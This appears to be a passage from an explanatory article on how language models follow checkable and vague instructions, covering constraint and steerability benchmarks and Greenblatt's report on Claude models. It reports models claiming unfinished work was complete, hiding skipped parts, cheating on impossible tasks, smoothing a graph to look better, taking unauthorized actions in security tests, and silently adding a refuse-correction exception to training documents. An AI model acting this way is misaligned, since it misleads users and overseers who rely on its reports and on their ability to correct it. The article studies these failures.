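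Part of the overall trend may come from obeying awkward constraints. Yoon and colleagues could separate this effect in their own training runs by comparing each model before and after training, but models from different companies have no common starting point and differ in size, data and much else. Yoon and colleagues note that models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction-following, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4, tend to combine high constraint satisfaction with low quality. But both developers also used judges for some tasks, and many of their competitors publish too little about their training to serve as a comparison.

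The OLMo 3 family allows a better comparison, because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three matched pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The earlier version also assigned the later version's answers a lower probability given the request alone, the same drift that constraint-only training produced. Because each pair differs only in the last stage of training, this is the strongest evidence of crowding out in released models. However, that stage also included tasks other than checkable constraints, which may have caused some of the decline.

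A developer could easily miss the problem because common evaluations don't reveal it. Artificial Analysis, a widely used independent tester, and several developers' technical reports measure instruction-following only by IFBench's constraint scores, under which the response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is a success.

### Many constraints at once

In 2025, leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench's new constraints. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested newer models by giving them between one and twelve constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types, all of which a program can check. The table shows six of the fifteen models. The last column gives the number of constraints at which a model first failed more than half of its prompts.

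| Model | Single constraints met | Prompts with all constraints met | Fails most prompts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.4% | 17.3% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved a lot within a few releases, but even GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably follow seven constraints at once. When given eight constraints, the fifteen models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

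Constraints rarely interfered with each other in this test, and failures were almost independent, so each added constraint was mostly another chance to fail. If every model had an independent 40.7% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, all eight would be met on fewer than one in a thousand prompts. The real figure is higher, presumably because a few strong models produced most of the successes. Asking models to plan before writing didn't help, but letting them correct their answers or try five times helped them meet one or two more constraints.

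Models still fail many of these constraints, even though developers could reward every one with a perfect grader. Each added constraint reduced compliance with requirements about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with requirements about words. So if a model follows "without alarming her" less reliably than "include the word 'fee'", the cause could be weak grading, but the first instruction could also be harder to follow.

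Vasileva also didn't measure response quality. One sample prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", so the essay can't contain the words "renewable energy". A model could pass by writing three paragraphs that no reader would connect with the subject.

### "Slightly" more formal

Users often ask for a change of degree, such as "slightly more formal" or "much easier to read". *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models moved a text when asked for such changes, and what else they changed. It used four attributes that a formula can score, each on a scale from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. "Slightly" meant a change of less than 0.2, and "much" meant a change of more than 0.5.

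Their main test used 64 texts, drawn from news articles, Reddit posts, English novels and movie synopses, with 32 requests for each. Each request asked for changes to three of the attributes. The analysis treats the original text, the target and the rewrite as points in a space with one axis for each attribute, and splits a model's error into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

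orthogonality = movement at right angles to that direction / size of the actual change

Suppose the stairlift company asks for its letter to be much easier to read, a change of 0.6. The rewrite is only 0.3 easier to read, and it is also 0.4 less formal, which the company didn't request. The change in readability is 0.3 short of the request, so miscalibration is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The total change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, meaning most of the change was a side effect.

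Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly decreased. The best Llama model had a median orthogonality of 0.718, so its typical rewrite was about 46 degrees away from the intended direction. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

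Some attributes seemed to be linked. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 also made the text more formal. Its error was higher when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they moved together (0.404). That is a problem for the stairlift company, which may well want a letter that is both simple and formal.

More detailed prompts didn't remove the side effects. But Chang, Schnabel and colleagues found that the best of four attempts by the small Llama model beat a single attempt by any model they tested, including GPT-4.1. So even the small model could write more faithful versions, but it didn't do so very often.

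They also trained that model on only reading difficulty and formality, and compared different rewards. Rewarding accuracy only along the requested direction more than doubled average orthogonality, from 0.147 to 0.366. Rewarding closeness to the target on both attributes cut average miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294 and left orthogonality nearly unchanged, at 0.160. So rewarding only the requested change made the model disturb the other attribute, and rewarding both attributes mostly prevented this.

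The study can't show how models handle tone. A user's "slightly" is vague, but it becomes checkable once researchers assign it a range of numbers. The readability formula doesn't measure whether a grandmother would understand the letter. The scoring also assumes that users want any attribute they don't mention left alone. Someone who asks for an easier letter might be glad to get a less formal one, and no formula can determine which rewrite better follows a prompt that leaves this open. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, are also now old.

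### Unfinished work that looks finished

Benchmark prompts are short, but people now give models projects that take hours, often with loose instructions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt published in April 2026, describes his experience using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on such projects.

On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and then reported that it had finished. Its reports tended to list many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and either omitted or understated the gaps. The missing parts were mostly the trickier ones, where nobody could see at a glance whether the model had done them. Greenblatt saw the same problem in Opus 4.6, though less often.

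In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described keeping the old code as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it answered that it hadn't.

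The model usually gave this kind of honest answer when asked directly. This suggests it often had enough information to detect that its work was incomplete, although, as Greenblatt notes, it may not have been using that information while it worked.

His attempts to fix the problem ran into a difficulty that all graders have. He gave the model a checklist and set up a program that let it stop only after it wrote a sentence stating that it had completed the task thoroughly. The program could check for the sentence but not for thoroughness, and the model sometimes wrote the sentence when its work wasn't thorough. Using a second AI as a reviewer helped more. But the reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports, and runs that cheated could look better to them while accomplishing less, so a developer who used such reviewers as graders would reward cheating.

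Greenblatt also thought that the models barely tried on the tasks that were hardest to check, such as conceptual writing. He suspects the causes are partly different here. The low effort looks more like undertraining than apparent compliance, since it doesn't necessarily involve hiding anything.

He acknowledges that he used the models in an unusual way, often giving them very difficult work outside ordinary software engineering and running many agents for long periods without supervision. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see much less of this behavior. He didn't count how often it occurred across a fixed set of tasks, and his comparison of the two models is rough because he was giving them different work by the time Opus 4.6 came out.

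### Is grading the cause?

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. That behavior would be apparent compliance. The guess fits what he saw, but he couldn't test it because he had no access to Anthropic's training.

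Greenblatt also observed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. He suggests that training may have penalized long work, or failed attempts that went over the limit. If so, the problem would come partly from how easy length is to measure. A length penalty is exact, so it could outweigh a reward for thoroughness, which depends on a grader's judgment. Opus 4.6 has a context window five times as large, and Greenblatt attributes most of its improvement to that.

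Difficulty is another explanation, because tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do. In a reply to the post, Wei Dai distinguished between an AI that doesn't try very hard and one that tries but makes innocent mistakes. He suggested that the second problem might be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Innocent mistakes don't explain the skipped work well, since the model answered direct questions honestly. They better explain cases such as tasks with complicated requirements, where Greenblatt thought the model had partly failed to understand.

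Other users' reports don't divide neatly between checkable and vague tasks either. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then dismissed the failing test as an old problem, almost never checking whether it was. It also never finished replacing an old function that the program used in more than about 100 places. Both failures would be easy to check for automatically. Perhaps nobody had checked for them in training, but the reports still show that a model can fail to do a task even when the result is checkable.

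Another commenter in the same discussion found that Claude behaved this way mostly after setbacks, when it wrote as if the task were impossible. Presenting failed tests as useful progress was surprisingly effective. Training could also have taught the model this reaction to setbacks, but the reaction is a narrower habit than trying to look successful everywhere.

The head of a company that uses AI to find security flaws described what looks like the opposite problem. When the model found no real flaws, it reported trivial ones, such as a missing login on a service that was never meant to have one. The company tries to make its tasks resemble those in training and to make the model think someone will check every part of its work. This resembles the experiment in which researchers changed what o3 believed about its grader, but the company didn't report a comparison with and without the warning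 that work would be checked.

### How insiders replied

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", accepted much of the post and thought after reading it that the behavior was more common than they had believed. But they argued that models were following simple habits that worked well on easily verified tasks, and weren't planning to deceive anyone. They listed several worse behaviors that people had expected from models this capable but hadn't seen, such as strategically seeking power or undermining oversight.

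Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that Claude models generally admit mistakes when asked. He was less sure about OpenAI's models, some of which had at least at one time reasoned about graders and how to satisfy them. In the post itself, he described the cause as mostly a jumble of motives and rules of thumb that did well in training. If that is right, the Claude models fall somewhere between Ngo's position and Christiano's, because they haven't simply learned to follow instructions but also don't seem to be working out what each instructor would rate highly.

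People with bad experiences are more likely to comment on a post like this one, so the number of similar stories is weak evidence of how common the behavior is. The stories are more useful as examples of what can happen. In one that a commenter quoted, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz asked Claude for a graph with an uncertainty band that included three kinds of variation. Claude left out one kind because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. Schwartz noticed only because he knew what the band should contain, so a user without that knowledge would not have reported the problem.

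### Newer models

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behavior would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as demanding for future models as his were for these. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on the questions that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing one.

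Some evidence of improvement came within days, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. One commenter said that Anthropic had claimed progress on many of the behaviors in the post when it announced the model. Another tried the model and found it better at finishing whole tasks. This commenter had heard at least a month earlier, from a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks, that Anthropic had introduced rules to prevent some of these behaviors. If those rules helped, that supports Greenblatt's guess about the cause. But the account of the rules is second-hand, and Opus 4.7 presumably differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways. Opus 4.7 also did much better on Vasileva's checkable constraints, so there is no obvious trade-off in this release between following checkable instructions and following vague ones.

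Models may not improve with every release. One user who had paid for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's top subscriptions thought that GPT models oversold their work less than Claude overall, but that GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.4 better than GPT-5.5. This is one person's impression, and the user's tasks may have changed between releases.

Before Greenblatt's post appeared, Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt was cautious about this, partly because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also looked very good in the company's reports. He noted that Mythos Preview still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. Early versions had occasionally tried to conceal their mistakes, but Anthropic reported no clear cases of this in the final version.

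*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had deliberately removed some safeguards for these tests. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents don't involve vague requests, but they suggest that models can still put a clearly stated goal ahead of limits on how to pursue it.

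*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, December 2026) describes a different way for a model to depart from a loosely worded instruction. Lundqvist was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make another model more willing to accept correction. He asked it to make this attitude believable "even in extreme cases". Opus 5.5 added an exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent, and didn't point this out. The experiment then failed on that kind of change. When Lundqvist pressed it, Opus 5.5 acknowledged that it had added the exception itself.

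Lundqvist presents this as an example of Claude doing worse on tasks it dislikes. Anthropic trains Claude to have values of its own, and a loose instruction leaves more room for them, so weak grading isn't an obvious explanation. The model may also have copied a familiar way of describing conscientious objection, whether or not it suited the experiment. Lundqvist calls the evidence "highly anecdotal", and it comes from a single project.

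He found the exception because it ruined an evaluation he was running. Many people who give a model loose instructions have no such test, so if they stop complaining, the models may have improved or the remaining faults may be harder to see. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that some of these tasks are hard to check only at first. Six months after a model writes a strategy memo, for example, the reader can compare its predictions with what happened. A developer could collect these comparisons and use them to grade the memo, much as the stairlift company could wait for the fee to rise and see who calls.
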